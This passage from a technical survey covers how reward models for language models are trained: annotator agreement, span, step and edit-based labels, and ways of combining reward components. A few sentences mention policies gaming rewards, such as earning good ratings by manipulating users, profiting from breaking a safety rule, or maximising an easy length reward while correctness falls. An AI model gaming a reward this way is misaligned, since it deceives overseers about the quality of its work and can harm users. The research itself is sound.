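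Careful recruitment doesn't raise agreement much. For *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, researchers gave 50 candidates a qualification test, kept 16 and paid them $16 an hour. Four people judged each pair of responses, and their average agreement was 67.0%, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven kinds of task. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), agreement between annotators was 0.72 on which response was better, with half credit when only one of them called a tie, and 0.84 on whether a single response was acceptable.

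These percentages include agreement by luck. Two people who toss coins agree half the time, and two people who accept nearly everything agree nearly always. Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance agreement is 50%, InstructGPT's 73% corresponds to a kappa of 0.46. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) reports a much lower kappa, 0.170, for people judging which of two texts would better achieve a stated outcome, on 200 examples.

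Two careful people may disagree about which response is better, partly because a response can be better in one respect and worse in another, and they may weigh the same faults differently. Asking them where the faults are avoids that weighing.

### Marking spans of text

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, gave the same group of crowd workers a fine-grained labelling task and a comparison task. The workers read answers to factual questions, along with the source passages the answers should rely on. In the fine-grained task, they marked every span that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and every span that was false or unverifiable. They also labelled the whole answer for missing information and rewrote it to fix its faults. In the comparison task, they saw four answers to a question and gave a preference for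 each of the six pairs.

The fine-grained task and the comparison task each took about six minutes per question and paid $1.65, which supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion that fine-grained feedback costs no more than preferences per question. Per answer, the finer labels cost $1.65 against about $0.41, because the fine-grained task covers one answer and the comparison task covers four. Marking spans alone might be cheaper, since an unknown share of the six minutes went to rewriting.

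Two workers annotated each of 300 answers. They seldom agreed on the exact boundaries of a faulty span, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error and whether part of a sentence was irrelevant. Wu and colleagues therefore trained their reward models on sentences and parts of sentences instead of the marked words. The workers agreed more on each type of fault than on the pairwise comparisons.

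The finer labels were also easier to learn from. A reward model trained on overall preferences picked the preferred answer 57.2% of the time. A model trained to compare answers only on missing information reached 70.9%, and the factual-error detector classified 77.8% of sentences correctly.

The effect on the trained policy was smaller. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large, a small model by current standards, with PPO. In a human evaluation on 200 questions, annotators rated the answers from fine-grained training better overall than those from preference training on 61 questions (30.5%) and worse on 49 (24.5%), with ties on the rest. Chance could easily produce that gap. The difference in completeness, 39 wins to 19, is more convincing. Preference training increased the number of irrelevant or repetitive passages compared with the starting model, but fine-grained training did not.

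Both methods cost the same per question, so this was a fair test of what each achieves on a fixed annotation budget. But it doesn't isolate the value of knowing where a fault is, because the fine-grained system also had separate reward models for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, and the completeness model scored only whole answers.

A second experiment in the same study does isolate the effect of denser rewards, without using finer labels. The task was to make GPT-2 produce less toxic text. Perspective, an existing toxicity classifier, scored the text after every sentence, and each sentence's reward was the change in that score. Toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.081, compared with 0.130 when the classifier scored only the finished text. Apart from a constant, the sentence rewards add up to the final score, so this is redistribution in the sense of the previous section. It required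 more computation because the classifier had to run once per sentence.

### Why single tokens are harder to judge

None of these annotators labelled single tokens, and the low agreement on span boundaries suggests why. Take the sentence "Sydney, founded in 1788, is the capital of Australia". One annotator marks "Sydney", because the capital is Canberra. Another marks "capital", because "largest city" would make the sentence true. Both are right and have found the same error, but their token labels don't overlap. They would agree if they labelled the whole sentence instead.

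Some faults can't be tied to particular tokens. If an answer about a medicine leaves out a dangerous side effect, for example, no token in it is wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore labelled missing information at the level of the whole answer.

Tokens are often not units of meaning. Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Proximal Policy Optimization for Query Generation*, give the example of "relevant", which one model's tokenizer might split into "re" and "levant" and another's into "relev" and "ant". They collected labels for words and copied each word's label to its tokens so the labels would work for models with different tokenizers.

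Agreement is also hard to measure when most tokens have no faults. If 3% of tokens are faulty and two annotators each mark 3% of tokens at random, they will agree on 94% of tokens but have a kappa of zero.

### Step labels in mathematics

Mathematical solutions already consist of steps, each usually right or wrong, so the step is a more natural unit to label. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, collected step labels on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. The researchers labelled the steps before it correct and the rest incorrect. One judgement per solution thus produced about six labels, for a total of 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

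To qualify as annotators, candidates had to find the first mistake in at least three of four solutions, and only 21 of 91 did. The researchers later dropped four of the 21 for disagreeing too often with others, which removed 21% of the training data. The remaining annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. These figures slightly overstate agreement, because the researchers measured it on the same problems they had used to remove people.

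Agreement beyond chance was much lower for solutions that reached the right answer. Annotators agreed 87% of the time on whether such a solution was sound throughout, but most were sound, so kappa was only 0.34. Uesato and colleagues explain that a wrong final answer usually comes with a clear mistake, while a flaw in a solution that ends correctly can be subtle. In one of five published examples of such flaws, the annotator objected only to a blank line.

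Uesato and colleagues measured the benefit of the labels by comparing a process reward model trained on them with an outcome reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct. The policy had already learned to imitate human-written solutions. In every row below, the reward model also helps choose the final solution from 96 attempts.

| Use of the reward model | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
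|---|---|---|
| Outcome model, selection only | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process model, selection only | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Outcome model, reinforcement learning and selection | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Process model, reinforcement learning and selection | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Outcome and process models differ by much less than the noise in the flaw ratings. In the first two rows, the share of solutions counted as flawed ranges from about 0.5% to more than 6%, depending on whether both annotators or only one had to object.

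The outcome model did so well because it had learned to judge steps. After every step, it predicted whether the final answer would be right. These predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the model's own training labels only 77% of the time. Noticing a bad step is probably easier for a model than working out the answer in advance. The outcome model also had far more data, since a program checked 96 solutions to each of 7,118 problems, about 683,000 solutions, at almost no cost.

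Even when the only human-written solutions to imitate were a handful in the prompt, reinforcement learning against the outcome model gave flawed reasoning in 5.5% of right answers, compared with 12.4% when correct final answers were rewarded directly. In this case, an auxiliary model trained on outcomes provided much of the benefit that step labels would have. Uesato and colleagues warn that mathematics may suit this approach unusually well, because bad reasoning seldom leads to the right number. In other fields, a model may get a good rating by behaving badly, for instance by manipulating the user.

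Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the exercise on a much larger scale for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from the harder MATH dataset. Annotators could label a step neutral, which left the decision about ambiguous cases for later. The researchers avoided showing them solutions with obvious errors, because feedback on those is less valuable. Collecting labels was too expensive for the researchers to test their choices at scale. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) credits both projects with showing that process reward models are more reliable than outcome models. That overstates the Uesato result, but models trained on step labels do better than outcome-trained ones on ProcessBench, a later test of finding the first wrong step.

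The models in both studies are now outdated. Current models rarely make the simple arithmetic errors on which annotators agreed so well. A larger share of their errors probably resembles the subtle flaws for which kappa was 0.34, so human step labels have likely become more expensive and less reliable.

Researchers have also changed what a step label means. Under Uesato's rule, a mistake in the third of eight steps makes the last six steps incorrect. In *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols, an early error does not automatically make later steps wrong. Annotators mark each faulty step and classify the error by type (action, object, parameter or state). Uesato's labels show whether the work so far is sound, while *BioPRM*'s show which steps need repair, so pooling the two datasets would give contradictory labels for the same text.

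### Labels from a language model's edits

The most common way to get token labels without human annotators is to ask a strong language model to correct a response and see which tokens it changes. *TLCR* (2024), short for token-level continuous reward, gave GPT-4 a request, the response that people had preferred and the one they had rejected. GPT-4 explained why the preferred response was better, then improved the rejected one with as few changes as possible.

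A standard algorithm finds the smallest set of additions, deletions and substitutions that turns the old text into the new. If GPT-4 changes "The capital is Sydney" to "The capital is Canberra", "Sydney" gets a negative label, "Canberra" a positive one, and the other words are neutral. A second model, the discriminator, learns from these labels to predict the probability D that a token is good, with 0.5 as the target for neutral tokens. During PPO each token receives the reward 2D − 1, which lies between −1 and 1.

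Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, used Claude-2 as the editor and trained the token scores differently. They define a response's score as the average of its token scores and apply the usual Bradley-Terry loss to the original and edited versions. If the two versions have the same length and the unchanged tokens keep their scores, those scores cancel and only the edited tokens affect the loss. The cancellation is usually only approximate, because a token after an edit has a different prefix and may get a different score.

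Both methods improved on ordinary PPO, but the experiments disagree about why.

| Training method | Xu and colleagues: win rate against a reference model | *TLCR*: score on MT-Bench, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs, one reward per response | 46.5% | 4.68 |
| Edited pairs, one reward per response | 51.2% | 4.21 |
| Edited pairs, token rewards | 51.6% | 5.04 |

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, almost all of the gain came from the edited pairs. Token rewards added 0.4 points, less than the margin of error of 1.8. A reward model can learn what matters from a pair that differs in only a few words, even if the label covers the whole response. In the *TLCR* experiment, the edited pairs made an ordinary reward model worse, and token rewards more than made up for the loss. The two projects used different datasets and editors, so the gain may come from edited pairs in one setting and token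 rewards in the other. In both, the editing model came from the same family as the judge (Claude in one, GPT-4 in the other), so the judge may favour policies that pick up the editor's habits. *TLCR* reports some evidence against this. Five people compared four systems on 100 requests and chose the *TLCR* response as the best 45% of the time.

The discriminator in *TLCR* predicted GPT-4's token labels with 81.4% accuracy. This shows that it learned to imitate GPT-4's edits, but people might not have marked the same tokens.

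Edits can cause correct text to be labelled as wrong, as an example from Xu and colleagues shows. A response names oxygen, silicon and iron as the most abundant elements in the Earth's crust and later describes what iron does. The editor replaces iron with aluminium and then has to rewrite the later sentence as well. That sentence correctly said that iron helps to form many minerals, but its tokens now count against the response. Edits also record only one of several possible repairs, and both methods assume that every edit is an improvement.

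### Language models as critics of words and steps

A language model can also mark good and bad passages without editing them. DRLC, a 2024 method that *TLCR* describes, gives the marked segments fixed rewards. In the query-generation work mentioned above, Ouyang and colleagues had Llama 3 70B label each word of a suggested web search as relevant or irrelevant to the user's history, then rate the whole query. They kept the overall rating as a constraint on the word scores because it is easier to give and less noisy. Their method raised the share of relevant queries by 2–4% compared with ordinary PPO, although a Llama model of the same size also judged relevance in the evaluation. Relevant words scored 2 and irrelevant ones 1, so adding words of either kind could raise the total, and the researchers had to add a length penalty.

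How well AI critics do depends on what they are asked to judge. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses the language model QwQ-32B to label the steps of models that search for documents before answering. The research team labelled 50 search-and-answer sequences by hand and agreed with 84% of QwQ-32B's labels. In an audit with a stronger model, agreement (kappa) was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer and 0.52 for searches. It was only 0.12 for reasoning steps, hardly better than chance, because the critic had to decide whether a thought contributed "new useful information".

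Labelling instructions can also introduce errors. Under the labelling guide for *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers subjects beyond mathematics, a step counts as bad if checking it would take extensive effort. A correct but difficult step can therefore get the same label as a mistake, and a policy trained on such labels may learn to avoid difficult steps.

### Labels from continuations and formal checks

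Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method, labels each step by sampling continuations from it, so it needs neither human annotators nor a critic. The label can be the share of continuations that reach the known answer, or "good" if at least one does.

Like a value model's prediction, such a label depends on whether the model can recover from a mistake. Suppose it recovers from a wrong step 20% of the time. With eight continuations, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, so the wrong step will usually count as good. If a step is right but the problem is so hard that only 5% of continuations succeed, the step will count as bad 66% of the time. Using the share of successes as the label avoids the sharp cut-off but still gives the wrong step a higher score than the right one.

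Formal tools can check the step itself. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) converts reasoning steps into logical statements and tests them with Z3, an automatic logic solver. It also generates formal versions of word problems for Isabelle, a proof assistant. The labels are as reliable as the checker if the translation is faithful, but translation is the weak point because a language model writes the formal versions of the word problems. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* replaces the learned step judge with program checks derived from the declared input and output types of each operation. This removes the need for step annotation, but it works only where such types can be declared.

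### Getting more from response-level labels

Instead of paying for finer labels, a developer can choose more carefully which pairs to label. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that earlier methods waste labels on pairs whose winner is already clear. Suppose a reward model estimates a score difference of 2.0 ± 1.5 for one pair and 0.1 ± 0.6 for another. A method that looks only for uncertainty would pick the first pair. But the first interval lies wholly above zero, so the winner is known. The second still includes zero. Zhao and Jun's rule picks the pair with the largest value of

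remaining uncertainty = width of the margin of error on one side − |estimated difference|

which is −0.5 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second.

In theory, their rule can need far fewer labels. In their worked case, all but one of d unrelated pairs have a true difference of 1, and the remaining pair has a small difference ε. Spreading labels evenly takes on the order of d/ε² labels, while their rule takes on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

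On real preferences from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the rule consistently beat five alternatives, including random choice, at predicting held-out labels. The reward model was a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model, far simpler than the reward models in ordinary use. When the trained scorers chose the best of eight responses, the advantage was smaller against some alternatives and not always distinguishable from zero. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a policy would gain. They aim to identify the winner of every pair correctly, which directs effort towards near-ties, where people disagree most and a mistake lowers quality only slightly.

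When responses already have numerical scores, from people or from a program, a reward model can learn the scores themselves (pointwise training) or the differences between the scores of responses to the same request (pairwise training). Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analyse the case in which a score is the sum of two parts, one for the quality of the response and one that depends only on the request. For example, raters may give 8 and 7 to two answers to an easy question but 4 and 3 to two answers to a hard one. Pairwise training uses only the difference, which is 1 for both questions. A pointwise model also has to learn the part due to the question, which may make it score the answers less accurately.

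Neither pointwise nor pairwise training is always better. Differences carry little information when the responses to each request are nearly alike, and pointwise training did better in simulations of this case with no request-related offset. In a test with real language-model responses, Lee and colleagues trained simple scorers on 800 requests, using scores from three existing reward models. They measured regret, the quality lost by following the scorer's choice instead of the best one. With 64 or more scored responses per request, pairwise training had lower regret for all three sources, and with 512 the reduction was between 9.7% and 24.0%. Even 64 responses per request means 51,200 scores, and human annotators typically see only two to nine responses per request, so this finding matters mostly where a program or model does the scoring.

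### What a thousand responses cost

The estimates below combine reported figures with assumptions, because few studies publish full costs. All human work costs $16.50 an hour, the rate Wu and colleagues paid, with one annotator per item and no charge for recruitment or management. Responses are 100 tokens long, close to the average in that study. For edits, the language model takes 600 tokens as input per response, at an assumed $10 per million, and generates 200, at an assumed $30 per million. For continuations, a solution has six steps, and a model generates eight continuations from each of the first five, at an assumed $1 per million tokens.

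| Label | Basis for the time or volume | Human hours | Cost per 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons among four responses | 6 minutes per four responses, from Wu and colleagues | 25 | $413 |
| Steps | 6.3 steps per solution, from Uesato and colleagues; 20 seconds per step assumed | 35 | $578 |
| Spans with fault types | 6 minutes per response, from Wu and colleagues | 100 | $1,650 |
| Single tokens | Span task plus an assumed 1 second per token | 128 | $2,108 |
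| Language-model edits | 800,000 tokens read and written | 0 | $12 |
| Sampled continuations | 2 million tokens written | 0 | $2 |

The figures for human labelling are minimums. Uesato and colleagues had 20% of their problems labelled twice and discarded 21% of the data. With the same checks, each usable solution takes about 1.5 judgements, which raises the cost of step labels to roughly $880. Using three annotators per item would triple the cost in any of the human rows, and mathematicians or doctors would charge several times the hourly rate.

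Edits are cheap only once someone has judged which response is worse. *TLCR* started from an existing set of human preferences and set aside about 45,000 pairs for the reward model. Editing one response in each pair would cost about $540 on these assumptions, compared with $74,000 for human span labels.

The price of sampled continuations depends heavily on length. A 10,000-token solution with 50 steps would need almost 2 million tokens of continuations. That would cost about $1,960 per thousand solutions, which is more than people charged to mark spans in short answers. Labelling only a few steps would reduce the cost proportionally.

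For $1,650, a developer could buy span labels on 1,000 responses or comparisons covering 4,000. Wu and colleagues in effect tested that choice, and the span labels gave slightly better results. Another $36 would cover the cost of having a language model edit the three lower-ranked responses to each question. Neither *TLCR* nor Xu and colleagues compared such edits with human span labels, so it is still unclear whether comparisons plus edits would do as well.

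## Experiments that add components to the response score

Components improve a reward model most reliably when they add information that comparisons of whole responses leave out, such as a test result, a rating for accuracy or a written safety rule. Other components remove a known bias, usually a preference for long answers, and their benefit appears mainly in the policy trained with the reward model. Researchers have also reported large gains from features computed from the response text, but over weak baselines. None of these components needs token-level labels, but developers must combine them into one number, and the order of two arithmetic steps can change which response the policy learns from most.

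| Component | What it brings in | Main source of any gain |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, test and format checks | Reference answers, test cases, layout rules | New information |
| Attribute heads | Ratings of separate qualities | New information |
| Length head or length model | The length of the response | Removal of a known bias |
| Extra language-modelling loss | The training text, used a second time | Less damage to what the model already knew |
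| Written critique | More computation, often a stronger model's judgement | Knowledge the scorer had not used |
| Rubrics and rules | Written criteria for a good answer | New information |
| Toxicity scores, predicted gaze and similar features | Another trained model's output | Still uncertain |

### Programs that check answers, tests and format

A verifier is a program that compares a response with something known in advance, such as a reference answer, a set of tests or a required layout. It needs no training and usually returns 1 or 0. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, built a reward for Python programs from seven such parts:

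reward = 0.05 × format + 0.05 × valid syntax + 0.05 × compiles + 0.25 × runs + 0.60 × passes all tests + 0.30 × similarity to the reference program + 0.20 × speed

The similarity score compares the structure of the two programs and ignores variable names. The speed score counts only if the program passes every test. To pass, a program must run, which requires it to compile, which requires valid syntax. Rewards for the earlier steps give a weak model something to learn from before it can solve a single problem.

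The weights prioritise correctness. A program that passes every test earns at least 0.95, while one that fails any test earns at most 0.70.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding a third reward when training a 7-billion-parameter model on 24,000 coding problems. The first two rewards were for the share of tests passed and for staying within a length limit, and the third was for code that runs without errors. With the rewards summed, adding the third cut the share of faulty programs on the CodeContests problems from 14.1% to 3.9% and raised the pass rate from 63.2% to 65.6%. On the Taco problems, it cut faulty programs from 37.7% to 30.0%, but the pass rate fell from 45.1% to 44.4% and more responses broke the length limit.

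### From several components to one number

The simplest way to combine components is a weighted sum. GRPO subtracts the average score within each group of responses to the same request, so a component's zero point has no effect, but its scale still matters. In an example from Hu and colleagues, one of three rewards varies so much more than the others that it accounts for 91% of the variance of the total. The policy then learns almost entirely from that reward, whatever the developer intended.

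Components on the same scale can cause a different problem. Suppose the policy writes four responses. Only the first is correct, and only the second and third follow the required format.

| Response | Correctness | Format | Advantage if summed first | Advantage if each component is normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.58 | 1.73 − 1.00 = 0.73 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | −0.58 + 1.00 = 0.42 |
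| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | −0.58 + 1.00 = 0.42 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −0.58 − 1.00 = −1.58 |

Summing gives totals of 1, 1, 1 and 0, and after GRPO's normalisation the correct answer earns no more than a well-formatted wrong one. Liu and colleagues call this reward collapse. Their alternative, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), reverses the order of the steps:

1. For each component separately, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
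2. Multiply each result by the component's weight and add them up.
3. Rescale the sums over the whole training batch, so that adding components does not make the updates larger.

The last column of the table shows the advantages before the third step, calculated with the same standard deviation as the earlier GRPO example. Liu and colleagues divide by n − 1 instead of n when computing the variance, which gives 0.63, 0.37, 0.37 and −1.37 and leaves the ranking unchanged.

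GDPO ranks the correct response first, although it does not treat correctness as more important than format. If a share p of the group passes a yes-or-no check, passing adds 1/√(p(1 − p)) to a response's normalised score relative to failing. Here that is 2.31 for correctness, which one response in four achieved, and 2.00 for format, which half achieved, so the first response leads the second by 0.31. The formula gives 4.1 both when one response in sixteen passes and when fifteen in sixteen do. A single failure on a format rule that nearly every response follows therefore counts about twice as much as it would if half the responses broke the rule.

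*BalCapRL* (2026) proves that summing first hides every trade-off between responses with the same weighted total. Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants. A developer who values correctness and good formatting equally should want the first three responses treated alike, as they are under the merging rule from the theoretical literature. One who cares more about correctness could double its weight. The totals would then be 2, 1, 1 and 0, which breaks the tie without a new algorithm. GDPO in effect sets new weights for every request, based on how much the responses happen to differ.

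*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) notes that rescaling a reward does not change its normalised value, so normalisation also cancels any weight applied beforehand. In the seven-part reward for code, weights of 0.05 on syntax and 0.60 on passing the tests would have no effect if applied before normalising. Liu and colleagues therefore apply the weights afterwards.

### Does normalising each component first help?

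Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a model chooses a software function and fills in its arguments. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1. Over five runs, GDPO raised the smaller model's average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.3% to 80.7%. With a simpler partial fix, which removes the division by the standard deviation from ordinary GRPO, 0% of outputs were correctly formatted.

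Other researchers have since compared the two methods while testing their own, and found smaller differences.

| Source | Task | Model size | Summed first | Normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Tool calling | 1.5 billion | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | Tool calling | 3 billion | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* | Database queries | 3 billion | 65.4% | 67.3% |
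| *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* | Database queries | 7 billion | 70.9% | 71.6% |
| *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* | Following instructions | 4 billion | 61.1% | 61.4% |
| *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* | Following instructions | 7 billion | 56.5% | 56.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | Programming | 0.5 billion | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| Hu and colleagues | Programming | 1.5 billion | 35.6% | 35.4% |
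| Hu and colleagues | Programming | 3 billion | 43.3% | 43.4% |
| Hu and colleagues | Programming | 7 billion | 47.3% | 48.9% |

Normalising the components before adding them rarely hurts performance and sometimes improves it by one or two points. For the smaller database model, the gain was about as large as the variation between runs. In the instruction-following tests, normalising made almost no difference, possibly because every component was a yes-or-no check on one constraint, so the scales already matched.

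Results from Hu and colleagues' own method, CorrGRPO, cast doubt on the idea that ties are the main problem. Like GRPO, CorrGRPO sums the components first, but it then divides by a number that depends on how strongly the components correlate and not on their scales. In the example of four responses, it gives 0.27, 0.27, 0.27 and −0.82, so the first three stay tied. It still had the best average in the programming tests at every model size, reaching 51.5% with the largest model. The size of the updates may therefore matter more than telling every combination of rewards apart.

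Developers can also change the weights during training. *SAW* (2026) does this because components stop improving at different times. On a tool-calling task, correctness levelled off quickly while format was still changing, so developers can't assume that models master the format first. When *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* combined SAW with GDPO on database queries, the average fell from 67.3% to 65.9% for the smaller model and rose from 71.6% to 72.2% for the larger one.

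*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method called GOPO that ranks the responses by score and ignores the size of the scores. This suits a learned reward model trained only on judgements of which of two responses is better. Four responses could receive advantages of −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1, however far apart their scores are. This prevents one extreme score from dominating, but it also makes a negligible difference in score count as a full step in rank.

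### Thresholds and vetoes

In a weighted sum, a response can make up for a fault in one component with a high score in another. If a broken safety rule costs 0.5 and a charming style earns 0.8, the policy can profit from breaking the rule. A veto prevents this by setting the whole reward to its minimum whenever a check fails. A threshold is milder and withholds one component until another reaches a set level. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, slightly simplified:

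reward k counts in full if reward l ≥ t, and is 0 otherwise

One experiment used competition mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Writing less is much easier than solving hard problems, so the models maximised the length reward within about 100 training steps while correctness fell. Lowering the weight on the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share of responses over the limit, but lowering it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

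Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With this change, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO scored 57.7% on AIME, a difficult math competition, up from 53.1%. It had scored 55.4% before this training, so giving the length reward regardless of correctness had made it less accurate. The share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the 85.6% before training.

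A threshold also discards information. If format counts only for correct answers in the example of four responses, all four format scores become 0, and the policy learns nothing from the good formatting of two wrong answers. When no response in a group is correct, both rewards are zero for every response. Thresholds therefore work best when the policy already meets the main requirement fairly often.

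### Attribute heads and a gate

When no program can check the answer, a reward model can learn separate scores for qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and safety. The best-known example is ArmoRM, from *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). It produces 19 attribute scores, and a small network called a gate weights them according to the request.

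*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes two stages of training for a reward model that combines attribute scores through a gate. The first stage fits the attribute scores to ratings of individual responses by linear regression, which runs on a CPU. The second freezes those scores and trains only the gate, using the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of responses, and needs a single GPU. Both stages take little compute because the underlying language model stays fixed.

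The final score is a weighted average:

score = weight₁(request) × attribute₁(response) + … + weight₁₉(request) × attribute₁₉(response)

Suppose there are only two attributes, accuracy and warmth. Response A scores 0.9 and 0.3, and response B scores 0.6 and 0.9. For a tax question, the gate might assign weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so A wins by 0.78 to 0.66. For a message from someone in mourning, it might assign 0.2 and 0.8, so B wins by 0.84 to 0.42. Using the same weights for both requests would produce the wrong result for one or a compromise on both.

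ArmoRM's gate takes only the request as input, according to *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models. The policy therefore cannot shift the weights in its own favour through its responses. ArmoRM also applies a fixed correction to the scores to reduce bias.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a collection of labelled response pairs for testing reward models, and clearly beat the Bradley-Terry reward model that supplied its frozen language model. Its lowest scores were 76.8 on difficult chat requests and 74.3 on a group of earlier test sets, which counts for half as much as the other categories. The results don't show how much of the gain came from the gate, because ArmoRM also learned from attribute ratings. These can record details that a preference between two responses leaves out, such as which one was more accurate and which was more polite.

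ArmoRM trains on ratings first and comparisons second. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains on both at once, with a preference head and several attribute heads on a shared network, and reports that each kind of training helps the other. Using both is consistent with the theory in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, in which neither kind of training is always better. Lee and colleagues also point out that earlier experiments disagree. Pairwise training beat direct fitting of scores in one study of mathematical reasoning, but neither was consistently better on Atari games.

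### Separating length from quality

Annotators often prefer longer answers, sometimes because they are more complete and sometimes only because they look thorough. A reward model trained on their choices can learn to favour length.

*Loose Lips Sink Ships* (2023) reduces length bias by training a second, smaller model alongside the main one. The small model learns the part of the preference that length explains, and the main model learns the rest. Adding their scores in the Bradley-Terry formula multiplies the odds that each model assigns to the preferred response, so the method is called a product of experts. Developers discard the small model after training.

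*ODIN* (2024) does the same with two heads on one network:

score during training = quality head + length head

score in use = quality head

The model is trained so that the sum of its quality and length scores predicts the annotators' choices. Additional loss terms train the length head to track response length and push the quality head's correlation with length towards zero. Suppose an annotator prefers a long response, which gets 0.4 for quality and 0.8 for length, to a short one, which gets 0.9 and 0.1. During training, the long response scores higher, by 1.2 to 1.0, which matches the annotator's choice. After training, only the quality score is used, so the short response scores higher, by 0.9 to 0.4.

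Both methods need only the token count, which requires no extra labels, and the assumption that length should not affect the score, so neither adds information about quality. Pairwise accuracy is a poor measure of their success, because the test labels usually contain the same bias as the training labels, and a model without the bias will disagree with some of them. A better test is whether the policy writes better answers of a given length, as policies trained with ODIN did. Removing all correlation with length can also lower the reward for useful content. If a medical answer is longer because it lists a dangerous side effect, it loses some of the credit for including it.

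The size of the length bias depends on the data. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) report that preferred responses in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. A correction designed for strongly biased data would have little to correct there. When developers know what length they want, they can also reward it directly, as Liu and colleagues did with their limit of 4,000 tokens.

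### Extra losses that preserve language ability

Replacing a language model's last layer with a scoring head and then training the model on a fairly small set of comparisons can distort what it learned from its much larger original training. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) introduced GRM, which keeps the old layer beside the new scoring head and trains both:

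loss = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text-generation loss

Here α is a small number. In one version, the text-generation loss trains the model to predict the tokens of the preferred response. The method uses the same comparisons as before, so it needs no new labels and very little extra computing. After training, only the scoring head's output is used to score a response.

GRM's largest gains came on types of requests absent from the training data. This fits its purpose, since a model that keeps its general language ability should score unfamiliar text more accurately. GRM cannot correct a bias in the comparisons. If annotators preferred padded answers, the text-generation loss would train the model to predict the padding.

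### Writing a critique before the score

An ordinary reward model scores a response in a single pass. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (2024) introduced CLoud, which first writes a critique of the response in natural language and then uses that critique to score the response.

1. A much larger language model writes critiques of responses, and the reward model learns to imitate them.
2. The reward model writes its own critiques of the training responses.
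3. The scoring head learns from the usual comparisons, with those self-written critiques as part of its input.

The second step matters because, in use, the scoring head will see only critiques that the model wrote itself. Compared with ordinary reward models built on the same language models, CLoud raised accuracy on RewardBench by 4.65 percentage points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 at 70 billion. Part of this gain probably came from the larger model that wrote the first critiques, and part from the extra computation, which lets the reward model check a claim or work through a sum before it gives a score.

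Generative reward models write the score as text. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), from DeepSeek, trains a model to write principles for judging the request, then a critique, then a score for each response. Reinforcement learning rewards the model when its scores rank the responses correctly, so response-level labels are enough to improve the critiques. Sampling several critiques and combining their scores improved accuracy further, especially when another model filtered out poor critiques.

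A critique often identifies the faulty sentence, so it is closer to a finer-grained label than the other components in this group. But both methods reduce the critique to one score for the whole response before the policy receives any feedback.

### Rubrics and rules

A rubric tells the grader what to look for. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), from OpenAI, breaks a safety policy into statements that are either true or false of a response, such as that it contains an apology or that it judges the user. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. A small linear model turns these probabilities into a score, which is then added to that of a reward model trained for helpfulness:

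total = helpfulness score + w₁ × P(statement 1 is true) + w₂ × P(statement 2 is true) + …

The researchers fitted the weights on a small set of artificial responses whose correct ranking followed from the policy. On a measure that balances refusing dangerous requests against answering harmless ones, the method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety labels. The rules add new information because they state directly what annotators would otherwise convey through thousands of choices. When the policy changes, developers can rewrite the rules and refit the weights without collecting new comparisons.

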